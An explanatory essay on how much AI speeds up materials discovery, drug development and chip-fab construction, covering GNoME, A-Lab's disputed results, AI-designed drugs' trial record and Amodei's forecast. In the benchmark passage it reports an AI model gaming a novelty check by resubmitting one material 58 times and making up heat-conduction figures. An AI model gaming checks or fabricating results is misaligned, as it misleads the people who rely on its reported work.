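The best-known predictions came from GNoME, a system that Google DeepMind announced in November 2023 and described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023). Software generated more than a billion candidates by replacing some of the elements in known crystals with others, and a neural network estimated the energy of each one. The team then checked the most promising candidates with density functional theory, a slower method that calculates energy from quantum physics, and used the results to train the network for the next round. The share of the network's selections that passed this check rose from under 6 per cent at the start to more than 80 per cent after six rounds.

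A crystal counts as stable in this test if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging themselves into other known compounds. GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystals that were stable when compared with previously known materials, but only 381,000 remained stable when the team also compared the new crystals with one another. Some of these could fail the test as more compounds are discovered. The calculation also assumes a temperature of absolute zero, and it does not show whether there is a way to make the crystal.

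Aykol (2024), of Google DeepMind, told a conference that 736 of the crystals "have already been made experimentally". Other laboratories made them without using GNoME's predictions. GNoME started from copies of materials databases saved in 2021, and laboratories kept making new crystals in the meantime. Merchant and colleagues found that 736 experimental structures in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a standard catalogue, matched ones that GNoME had predicted independently.

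The matches are good evidence that some of the predictions are right, but they do not give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. Aykol also points to a later study by Miura and colleagues in which chemists did use GNoME's database to make new materials.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of predictions that were at once credible, new and useful. They picked ten crystals at random from the 384,870 in the public list and found a known counterpart for every one, usually a more symmetrical version of the same structure. More than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. About 23,500 more contain other highly radioactive elements, such as plutonium. Together, these entries make up about 11 per cent of the list.

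Ten crystals is a small sample. If a quarter of the list, nearly 100,000 crystals, had no known counterpart, ten random picks would miss all of them about 6 per cent of the time. Cheetham and Seshadri expect the list to contain some strikingly new compounds and think the underlying approach is sound. A variant of a known crystal can also be valuable. In earlier work, they found that most breakthroughs in materials came from exploring compounds chemists already knew.

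Cheetham and Seshadri's objection about usefulness is harder to answer. They call a compound a material only once it has shown some function, and nobody had demonstrated one for the crystals on the list. Merchant and colleagues had picked out 528 as promising lithium-ion conductors, which could replace the liquid in today's batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri reply that the examples contain a kind of ion that lets lithium move easily but tends to break down at the voltages batteries need, so a crystal that is stable on its own can still fail in a battery. Oxides and fluorides withstand those voltages but bind lithium too tightly.

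### A-Lab's 17 days

A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tries to make predicted crystals without human help. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. For each target, software trained on published recipes proposes up to five new ones. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours, let them cool, grind the product and measure it by X-ray diffraction. If the target makes up less than half of the product, the lab tries a different recipe.

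When the paper first appeared, in November 2023, its title included the phrase "novel materials". The paper reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71 per cent. People then made two more by regrinding and reheating failed products, which brought the total to 43.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 products and concluded that none was new. The original paper had classed 36 of them as full successes and seven as partial ones. Leeman and colleagues found at least one serious error in 35 of those 36:

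| Error | Number of the 36 affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurement very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis differs from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are arranged as predicted, and a known compound has the same atoms in a less regular arrangement | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

They accepted that A-Lab had made three compounds as predicted, but other chemists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. By that count, A-Lab's success rate was 5 per cent.

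### Misreading a diffraction pattern

The atoms in a crystal form evenly spaced layers that reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the distances between layers, and their heights depend on the types and positions of the atoms. A powder consists of tiny crystals pointing in every direction, so, as MIT News explains, its pattern contains less information about the three-dimensional structure than the pattern from a single large crystal.

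To identify a powder, researchers guess which crystals it contains, calculate the pattern those crystals would produce, and adjust the details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This procedure is called Rietveld refinement. The guess can be wrong even when the match is close, because different crystals can have nearly identical patterns.

Most of A-Lab's errors involved disorder. A crystal with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom is ordered if the nickel atoms sit in particular places in a repeating pattern, and disordered if each metal site has a one in four chance of holding nickel. Standard quantum calculations require a specific atom at each site, so the Materials Project, the public database that supplied A-Lab's targets, contains only ordered crystals. But similar atoms tend to mix in a hot furnace, forming disordered crystals.

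Leeman and colleagues show how this affected the target Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two that needed human help. The ordered crystal should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had none. The spacing between the atoms was about a quarter of the way from that of magnesium oxide to that of nickel oxide, as expected if a quarter of the metal atoms were nickel. The powder therefore seems to have had the right elements in the right proportions, but in a disordered form that chemists had studied for years.

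In some cases, the two forms produce nearly identical X-ray patterns. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, for example, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and swapping them barely changes the pattern. Five of A-Lab's products combined lead and antimony with another metal. Leeman and colleagues think these were probably disordered compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s.

Other samples were probably mixtures. The published analysis of one supposedly new phosphate left several peaks unexplained. All of them matched chromium oxide, a common impurity, and a known phosphate without chromium accounted for the rest of the pattern. More generally, Leeman and colleagues object that the analysis tested for signs of the target without checking whether known substances explained the pattern better. That check is essential because the standard catalogue has some 200,000 entries.

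### The replies and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, answered the first criticisms in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he published further data that he said confirmed the compounds, and conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better. He wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes the further data as evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. Such evidence would not settle how the atoms were arranged, which was the main point in dispute.

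In January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction* that reduced the result from 41 of 58 targets to 36 of 57. They dropped one compound because it had been in the software's training data, and stopped counting four others as successes because diffraction alone could not show whether they were present. They also replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the paper's title, explaining that they had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily to science. Reviewers assessed the new analysis after publication.

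The corrected total of 36 and the critics' total of three are counts of different things. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it. They reanalysed every pattern by hand and could not satisfactorily explain any of the 36 without the target. Leeman and colleagues argue that a disordered version is usually a known substance, not the predicted one. A-Lab may therefore have made most of its targets, if disordered versions count, without discovering a new substance. The two groups may still disagree about individual samples, since the critique appeared before the new analysis.

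A-Lab ran its experiments in 17 days, but its builders took more than two years to correct their account of what it had made, and little of that delay came from physical work. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes an automatic search that within seconds found close matches in the standard catalogue for all 43 products. Those matches would have given the team reason to check its results again before publishing, although a close match does not prove that two crystals are the same.

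Software for reading the patterns has also improved. *Dara* (2025) presents a program that tests several rival explanations of each pattern and matched a human expert in a comparison. In a 2026 experiment reported in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel*, the program identified the main ingredients of every sample but sometimes missed small impurities. People still check the results when accuracy matters. For *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a collection of A-Lab reactions, two experts independently reviewed each scan.

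### What autonomous laboratories speed up

A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. It now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026). But a furnace run takes as long for a robot as for a person, so the gain is mainly in throughput.

The short heating time may be why A-Lab failed to make some of its targets. It missed 17, and Szymanski and colleagues attribute 11 of these failures to slow reactions. People managed to make two of the missed targets by regrinding and reheating, which suggests that more time in the furnace would help with others, though each test would then take longer.

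Software can save time by avoiding unnecessary tests. A-Lab recorded which pairs of ingredients reacted and what they formed. If a new recipe would lead to the same intermediate products as an old one, A-Lab could skip the rest of the test. This reduced the number of possible recipes by up to 80 per cent, which supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that AI could make scarce experiments go further. However, 30 of the 36 confirmed targets came from the initial recipes, so only six depended on results from its earlier tests.

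A-Lab increased the yield of a compound of calcium, iron and phosphate by about 70 per cent by finding a route that avoided two unhelpful intermediates. Leeman and colleagues found significant problems with all of the 43 products except this one, which another laboratory had already reported.

A-Lab's robots still depend on people: when a rack jams or an ingredient runs out at night, Scientific American reports, the lab alerts a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem remotely. Ceder's team is installing furnaces that will let researchers follow a reaction as it happens, whereas they now see only the ingredients and the final product. Each run would take just as long but provide much more information, so the laboratory might need fewer runs.

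Yang (2024), in *Automating Scientific Discovery*, expects autonomous laboratories to work best where experiments are quick or cheap, robots can handle the samples, and there are too many possible designs for existing theory to narrow down. Thin-film solar cells fit this description. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* cites a system that can make and measure an estimated 216 devices in a working day. Some biochemistry fits too. Scientific American describes an OpenAI agent that used Ginkgo Bioworks' robots to run more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of making proteins without living cells by 40 per cent compared with a published benchmark.

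Setting up a laboratory for a new kind of experiment usually takes specialist engineers. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues use AI agents to develop the missing controls and procedures, first in simulation and then on real equipment. In one demonstration, the agents prepared a laboratory to make quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals) in 96 small wells. The reaction still took eight hours at 60 °C.

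Andrew Beam, of the start-up Lila Sciences, told Scientific American that most Nobel-worthy discoveries are limited by intelligence, not throughput. His company builds AI for scientific reasoning, so he has a commercial interest in this view. If he is right, robots alone will mostly produce small improvements, and a large speed-up will depend on AI that chooses better questions.

### Recipes and chemical insight

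AI still has difficulty finding ways to make the crystals it predicts. For its benchmark, *Material Discovery Bench*, the company Discovered Materials asked seven models to find electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which could help cool stacked chips. The models proposed more than 500 previously unknown crystals that passed computed tests of stability, strength and heat conduction, and they had to provide a recipe for each. Only one recipe, by GPT-5.6 Sol, was plausible enough for a chemist to attempt, and the company is now trying it.

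A language model graded the recipes using criteria that human experts had written. The grades weren't based on experiments, so some of the rejected recipes might work. Newer models may also write better ones. The benchmark also shows how models exploit a weak check. In one run, Claude Fable 5 got past the novelty test by submitting the same material 58 times, described with larger and larger repeating units. In another, it made up the heat conduction figures for 15 submissions in a row.

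Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that AI also needs deep chemical insight, because data are too scarce and synthesis too complex for it to succeed by learning from data alone. GNoME's list supports their view. Many of its crystals have different rare-earth metals in separate positions, but Cheetham and Seshadri point out that these metals are so similar that a chemist would expect them to mix.

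Developers can build some of this insight into software. Winn describes CrysVCD, an MIT tool that applies rules about the electrons around atoms before an AI model generates a crystal. Nearly 70 per cent of the resulting designs passed a strict computed test of stability, though a stable design still needs a method for making it. An AI system might supply the insight itself, so Smit and Garcia's argument does not imply that human chemists must stay involved.

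Robots could also reduce the shortage of data by recording every failure, as Periodic Labs plans to do. McKay reports in *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”* that the company raised $300 million at its launch. Its co-founder Ekin Dogus Cubuk worked on GNoME and A-Lab. According to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, the company uses robots to make and measure powders, and hopes to find a high-temperature superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance and needs less extreme cooling than most superconductors.

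The company wants experiments to provide feedback for its AI, much as Lean does for mathematical AI. That makes it even more important to read diffraction patterns correctly. If the software mistakes a known mixture for a new compound, the AI will learn from a false success and may learn to produce more of the powders that the software misidentifies.

### From samples to products

In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by one of its doctoral students, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper described a company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. Those with the tool reportedly discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, and product innovation reportedly rose by 17 per cent. For a few months,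 this had seemed to be strong evidence that AI also speeds up the path to products, and leading economists had praised the work.

The paper had seemed to offer a controlled comparison that ran from discovery to product, which other studies lacked. Without it, there is little basis for a numerical estimate of how much AI speeds up industrial materials research. Forecasts that still rely on its figures deserve less weight.

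Winn wrote in August 2026 that the millions of AI-generated designs had not led to a huge leap in the number of new materials used to improve products such as computer chips and rockets. If the Materials Genome Initiative's range of 10 to 20 years still held, a new class of materials that chemists began to study in 2026 would first appear in a product between 2036 and 2046. Automated research could bring that date forward only if it shortened testing and factory work as well as the search.

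## Medicines: cells, animals and clinical trials

A new medicine, like a new material, usually begins with a search for a promising substance. It is then tested in cells, animals and people, so much of the time is spent waiting for living things to grow, fall ill or recover. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, cites estimates that developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. AI has made the search much faster but has so far done little to shorten the trials.

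### From target to approval

Developers first choose a target, usually a protein that they think causes or worsens a disease. They look for a molecule that acts on the target, adjust its structure, and test it in cells and animals. The molecule they choose for human trials is called the candidate. According to Santoro (2026), getting from a target to a candidate traditionally takes four to six years.

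Human trials then follow, in three phases. The table combines Santoro's average costs with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures collected by AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Phase | Purpose | People | Duration | Share that move on | Average cost of a study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check safety and find the dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | 70% | $4 million |
| 2 | See whether the drug seems to work | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% | $13 million |
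| 3 | Compare it with the alternative on a large scale | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | $20 million, often far more |

Multiplying these shares suggests that 6 or 7 per cent of candidates get through all three phases. *AI-Driven Drug Discovery* puts the share that win approval at about 10 per cent. An estimate in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives cancer drugs less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all three phases, which take 10.8 years on average.

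Santoro attributes most of the $2.6 billion to trials and the failures within them. At the FDA's success rates, one success takes about 16 candidates in phase 1, 11 in phase 2 and four in phase 3. If each candidate had one study of average cost in each phase it entered, the trials would cost less than $300 million in total. Developers often run several studies in a phase, and the $2.6 billion also includes earlier research and the cost of tying up money for a decade.

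### Three kinds of delay

Some of the waiting in clinical trials comes from how slowly a disease progresses. Rentosertib is Insilico Medicine's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In the phase 3 trial, which began in September 2026, each patient takes either the drug or a placebo for a year. Because the disease progresses slowly, researchers running a much shorter trial could miss a real benefit or mistake a temporary one for a lasting one.

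The whole trial will take much longer than a year. AIAIAI.FYI gives October 2029 as the expected date of the main results, 37 months after the first dose. That leaves 25 months to find about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and to collect and analyse the data. If recruitment takes two years, each centre will enrol one patient every three and a half months on average. Another company, Generate Biomedicines, gave an asthma drug to its first phase 3 patient in January 2026 and does not expect to finish enrolling until the first half of 2028.

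Paperwork adds further delays. The biologist Blekhman says in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that a successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Universities then negotiate over data and materials, and committees review the risks to people and animals. AI could draft the documents and search medical records for suitable patients, but it could not increase the number of patients with a rare disease or make them agree to take part.

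Regulatory review is usually the shortest of these delays. The FDA began a priority review of the psoriasis drug zasocitinib in September 2026, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected decision date. Removing a six-month review from a 12-year project would shorten it by only 4 per cent. Regulators affect the total much more through the evidence they ask for, which determines how many patients a company must recruit and how long it must follow them.

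### Faster searches and better predictions

If a drug project takes 12 years, including four before human trials, AI that made those four years instant would cut the total to eight, a speed-up of 1.5 times. The savings so far are smaller. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* says the company takes an average of 13 months to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. Saving that much time in a 12-year project would speed it up by 1.1 to 1.3 times.

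Now suppose AI raises the share of candidates that succeed in trials from 10 to 30 per cent without speeding up any step. Companies would get three times as many approved drugs from the same number of trials.

Patients might still get a treatment earlier. If researchers tested candidates for a disease one at a time, and each failure took five years to discover, a 10 per cent success rate would mean an average of nine failures, or 45 years, before they began testing one that worked. At 30 per cent, the average would be 2.3 failures, or about 12 years. Companies test many candidates in parallel, so real waits are shorter, but every failure still takes up trial patients and money.

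Jack Scannell, a drug industry analyst, argues that better predictions of what works in people matter more than faster screening. In 2012, he and his colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. Over the same period, chemists had become vastly faster at making and screening molecules.

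Scannell and Jim Bosley proposed an explanation in 2016: the cells and animals that researchers use to choose drugs are often poor guides to people. A simple model shows why this matters so much. Suppose that every compound gets a laboratory score, that scores and clinical value both follow bell curves, and that the correlation between them is ρ. If researchers choose the compound with the highest score, then:

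Expected clinical value = ρ × expected highest score

Screening scores and clinical values are both measured in standard deviations above the average, and ρ is the correlation between them. The expected highest score is 3.24 among 1,000 compounds and 3.85 among 10,000. If ρ is 0.5, screening ten times as many compounds raises the expected clinical value of the winner from 1.62 to 1.93. Raising ρ to 0.6 with only 1,000 compounds gives 1.94. In Scannell and Bosley's more detailed model, raising the correlation by 0.1 could similarly help as much as screening ten times, or even a hundred times, as many compounds.

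By this reasoning, an AI system that designs millions of molecules will help much less than one that can identify which targets matter in human disease. Trial results give some indication of which kind of system drug developers now have.

### How AI-designed drugs have done

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) examined drugs from companies built around AI. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of the 24 drugs with phase 1 results had succeeded (about 87 per cent), well above the historical average. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded, which is about average.

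*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation for these results. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, including whether it is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the drug's target helps patients. The results therefore suggest that AI has become good at designing molecules but no better than people at choosing targets.

Ten drugs are too few to be sure of this. With four successes in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. The good phase 1 results might also be partly due to the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' point that most AI programmes work on established biology, where safety problems are less likely.

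Santoro reports an estimate that AI roughly doubles a drug's overall chance of reaching the market, from 5–10 per cent to 9–18 per cent. All of that gain comes from phase 1, and its size depends on assuming that about half of drugs have historically passed that phase. If the historical rate is instead 70 per cent, the FDA's figure, raising it to 85 per cent would multiply the overall chance by only 1.2.

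Rentosertib is the most informative case, because AI helped choose both the protein it targets, TNIK, and the molecule itself. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from target to drug candidate took about 18 months. After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks (*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*). Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting which treatment.

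The trial's main purpose was to check safety. Between 72 and 83 per cent of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 per cent on placebo. The most common treatment-related reasons for stopping early were liver problems and diarrhoea. Xu and colleagues also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after inhaling fully. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo.

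This evidence is encouraging but weak. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the high dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals gives a difference of 119 ml between the groups, with an interval from −11 to 248 ml, so chance could still explain it. The phase 3 trial has more than four times as many patients and lasts four times as long.

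As of 18 November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI listed no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. Zasocitinib is the closest to approval. In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 per cent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports another phase 3 trial that compared it with deucravacitinib, an older drug with the same target. Zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in 36.5 per cent of patients, compared with 13.9 per cent for deucravacitinib.

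It is debatable whether this counts as a success for AI. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, used machine learning and physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but the target was already well known. The company's head of research says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". The compound dates from 2020, so if the FDA approves it in March, even this fairly smooth project will have taken about seven years to get from molecule to product.

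IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) lists several other drugs that failed for familiar reasons. BenevolentAI's eczema cream did not reduce itching or inflammation, and Schrödinger stopped a cancer drug after two patients died from the treatment. Recursion dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, although it had looked promising in phase 2. The consultancy also cites a conference study that found 117 AI-enabled drugs in human trials. Sixty had completed phase 1 but only eight had completed phase 2, so a reliable success rate for later phases is still years away.

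### Amodei's forecast

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the first 5 to 10 years after such AI exists. He means AI that does everything a biologist does, including inventing methods and directing experiments through robots or people.

His main reason is that a few discoveries drive most of the progress. These are usually tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He estimates that about one such major discovery is made each year, and that together they account for more than half of progress in biology. He thinks many more talented researchers could raise the rate at least tenfold.

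Amodei points out that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Successful projects often had little money or began as afterthoughts. Since most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, AI systems could pursue many at once. He does not expect a hundredfold speed-up, because experiments take time and some must follow others.

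The history of CRISPR supports his view of discovery, but looking only at famous successes makes missed chances seem easier to spot than they were. Biologists in the 1980s knew about thousands of other curiosities that have never become useful tools.

The overall speed-up also depends on the rest of biology. Suppose that tools account for half of progress and start to arrive ten times as often, while everything else continues at its old pace. If the two halves add up, progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. If each tool needs slow follow-up work before it is useful, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 1.8 times. Amodei assumes that most other advances follow from the tools, so his forecast holds only if the follow-up work also speeds up about tenfold.

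After a discovery, a new medicine still has to go through clinical trials. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut chosen stretches of DNA, and Britain approved the first medicine based on it in November 2023. The companies developing the medicine treated their first trial patient in early 2019, so trials and review took nearly five of the 11 years between discovery and approval. If biologists had discovered the method in 1990, the medicine might have arrived much earlier, but the trials would probably have been no shorter.

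### Biologists' objections

Blekhman cites Amdahl's law to argue that AI does not yet speed up the steps that limit how fast research goes. Reading papers and forming hypotheses might take up only 5 per cent of a project. The rest goes on work such as growing cells, breeding mice with the right genes, waiting for them to age, and repeating failed experiments. This is a good argument about present tools, but it is weaker against Amodei's forecast of AI that also plans and runs the experiments.

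In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty of Asimov Press makes a more basic objection. He thinks that even a superintelligent biologist would first need better measurements and faster experiments. He points out that inserting a piece of DNA into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes at best, and human cells about once a day. Biologists also cannot reliably predict whether a plant gene will work in *E. coli* without trying it.

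McCarty thinks these speeds could be increased. *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium from a salt marsh, divides every 9.4 minutes, so using it in place of *E. coli* could save a day or two on some experiments. Methods that copy DNA without living cells could save more. But he doubts that robots will soon take over experiments, because they often fail for reasons nobody thought to record. He quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse and whose laboratory spent six months finding out that one project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket.

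The OpenAI agent that directed Ginkgo Bioworks' robots worked under favourable conditions. It made proteins without living cells, so it did not have to wait for anything to grow, and yield was a clear measure of success. The robots could also run many mixtures side by side. The agent would have few of these advantages if it were testing whether a protein slows a disease in mice.

FutureHouse's system, Robin, proposed a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. People did the laboratory work, and Robin analysed the data. A reader of Blekhman's essay pointed out that Robin had suggested testing drugs on cells taken directly from the retina, with natural material for them to digest. The laboratory instead used a standard cell line and beads, which were quicker to obtain. This shortened the test cycle but perhaps made the result a poorer guide to what happens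 in an eye, a trade-off Scannell warns about.

Blekhman also describes a start-up called Capable, which says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. The company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory, not from AI. But the example is evidence against the most pessimistic view, because it suggests that much of the usual delay does not come from biology.

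### Ways round long trials

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statistics partly support him. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Zasocitinib's effect is so large that about ten patients in each group would usually be enough to show that it beats a placebo.

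Takeda, which is developing the drug, nevertheless has results from nearly 3,000 patients, because trials must also look for harm. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one person in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take it for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. Takeda reports that 3.0 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had a serious adverse event within 16 weeks, compared with less than 1 per cent on placebo. The drug may not have caused all of these events, but a trial with ten patients in each group could not have revealed the difference. A strong effect reduces the time needed to show that a drug works much more than the time needed to find rare harms.

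Trials can also save time by using a surrogate measure, an early sign that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For rentosertib, the surrogate is lung capacity, which changes long before anyone could count deaths. Verge Genomics used a marker of nerve damage in the blood to test a drug that AI had found for the nerve disease ALS. The marker rose instead of falling, and the drug went no further than an early trial.

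Surrogates can mislead, though. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a warning of sudden death. Researchers later ran a large trial and found that two of the drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate. AI could find better surrogates by searching old trials, but researchers would still have to check each new one against the real outcome. For a slow disease this takes years, so the surrogate would save time only for drugs tested afterward.

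Adaptive designs let researchers change a trial while it is running, for instance by dropping a treatment that is not working and adding another. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested several COVID-19 treatments at once in ordinary hospitals, enrolled its first patient in March 2020. By mid-June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. Doctors needed to follow each patient for only 28 days. If the outcome takes a year to appear, researchers may have enrolled most of the patients before they have any results to guide changes to the trial.

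In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. The FDA approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 largely because it protected volunteers who drank live cholera bacteria. The challenge trial shortened the test of whether the vaccine worked, but the company still gave it to more than 3,000 people to check its safety. Challenge trials suit infections that doctors can treat reliably, but researchers could not ethically give volunteers cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

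The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that the whole process can go faster. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days in January 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use 11 months later, about nine months after the first volunteer received a dose. A perfect AI could have saved at most two days of design work. Development was faster because governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped trial phases, and regulators examined data as they came in. Scientists had also been working on mRNA and related coronaviruses for years.

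The rapid spread of the virus made the trials quicker. Within a few months, 196 of Moderna's roughly 30,000 volunteers had caught COVID-19, of whom 185 had received the placebo and 11 the vaccine. A vaccine against a rare infection, or one that was only slightly effective, would have taken far longer to test.

Amodei thinks the mRNA vaccines should have been approved in about two months. Moderna gave its two doses four weeks apart and began counting cases two weeks after the second, so cases in a participant's first six weeks did not count toward the main result. The FDA also wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half of the participants. Approval in two months would have meant relying on antibody levels or a challenge trial, and accepting less evidence about safety. His more general estimate, about a year from start to finish for a drug, is plausible for strong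 treatments with quick results and plenty of patients, but rentosertib's phase 3 trial alone will take about three years.

### Why ageing is the hardest case

Research on ageing faces nearly all of these difficulties. Ageing unfolds over a lifetime, as McCarty notes, and researchers cannot learn everything they need from animals that live only a few years. Amodei accepts that drugs against ageing will need to be tested faster than human lifespans allow.

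A trial could again show some of a drug's benefit quickly if the effect were very large. About 2 per cent of 70-year-olds die each year. To show that a drug reduces their death rate by 10 per cent, researchers would need to follow about 30,000 people for five years. If the drug halved the death rate, following about 4,300 people for one year would be enough.

But that would be far from showing that the drug doubled the human lifespan. An adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years, so a drug that halved the risk at every age would add only about eight years of life. A one-year trial also could not show whether the benefit would last, or whether harm would appear after 20 years of treatment. This matters more for ageing than for cancer, because the people taking the drug might be healthy 40-year-olds with a great deal to lose.

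Researchers have tried to avoid the wait with ageing clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA or from proteins in the blood. A treatment might lower this estimate within months, but researchers would still have to follow treated people until enough had died to know whether it lengthens life. AI could propose hundreds of better clocks in an afternoon, and researchers could use stored blood samples from old studies to find which ones predict death in untreated people. They couldn't use those samples to find out whether a drug that slows a clock also postpones death.

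## Chip factories, fusion plants and particle accelerators: waiting for construction

Chipmakers, fusion engineers and particle physicists often need a machine that costs billions of dollars and takes years to build before they can run their next important test. AI can speed up the design, but builders still have to pour the foundations, manufacturers have to make the parts, and engineers have to get thousands of components working together before the machine produces its first result.

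### From decision to full output

An advanced chip factory, or fab, builds up patterns of tiny circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC is the leading maker of advanced chips. In its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei says that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". A new fab therefore takes three to five years to reach full output.

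To build a chip factory, a company first needs permits and a large site with little vibration and reliable water and electricity. Builders put up the shell and then the cleanroom, where filters keep dust off the wafers. Engineers then install the machines and connect them to power, gases and chemicals. According to Semiconductor Digest, a large factory can hold 2,000 machines with an average of 50 connections each. Finally, engineers tune the process until enough of the chips on each wafer work.

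*2026 Semiconductor Fab Construction Timeline and Global Capacity Utilization Analysis*, a page by the supply-chain vendor Supplyics, gives rough time ranges for the steps after permits. The shares use the midpoint of each range.

| Step | Months | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Build the shell | 12–18 | 31% |
| Finish the cleanroom | 9–12 | 22% |
| Install and test the machines | 12–15 | 28% |
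| Tune the process | 6–12 | 19% |

The total of 39 to 57 months fits Wei's timetable, although some steps can overlap.

VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, found that 635 fabs took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. In the United States the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while in Taiwan it was 642 in the 2010s. These figures exclude permits, which add a delay that varies greatly between countries. An American air-quality permit alone can take 12 to 18 months for a large project. Full federal environmental reviews averaged four and a half years, but in 2024 Congress exempted many subsidised fabs from them.

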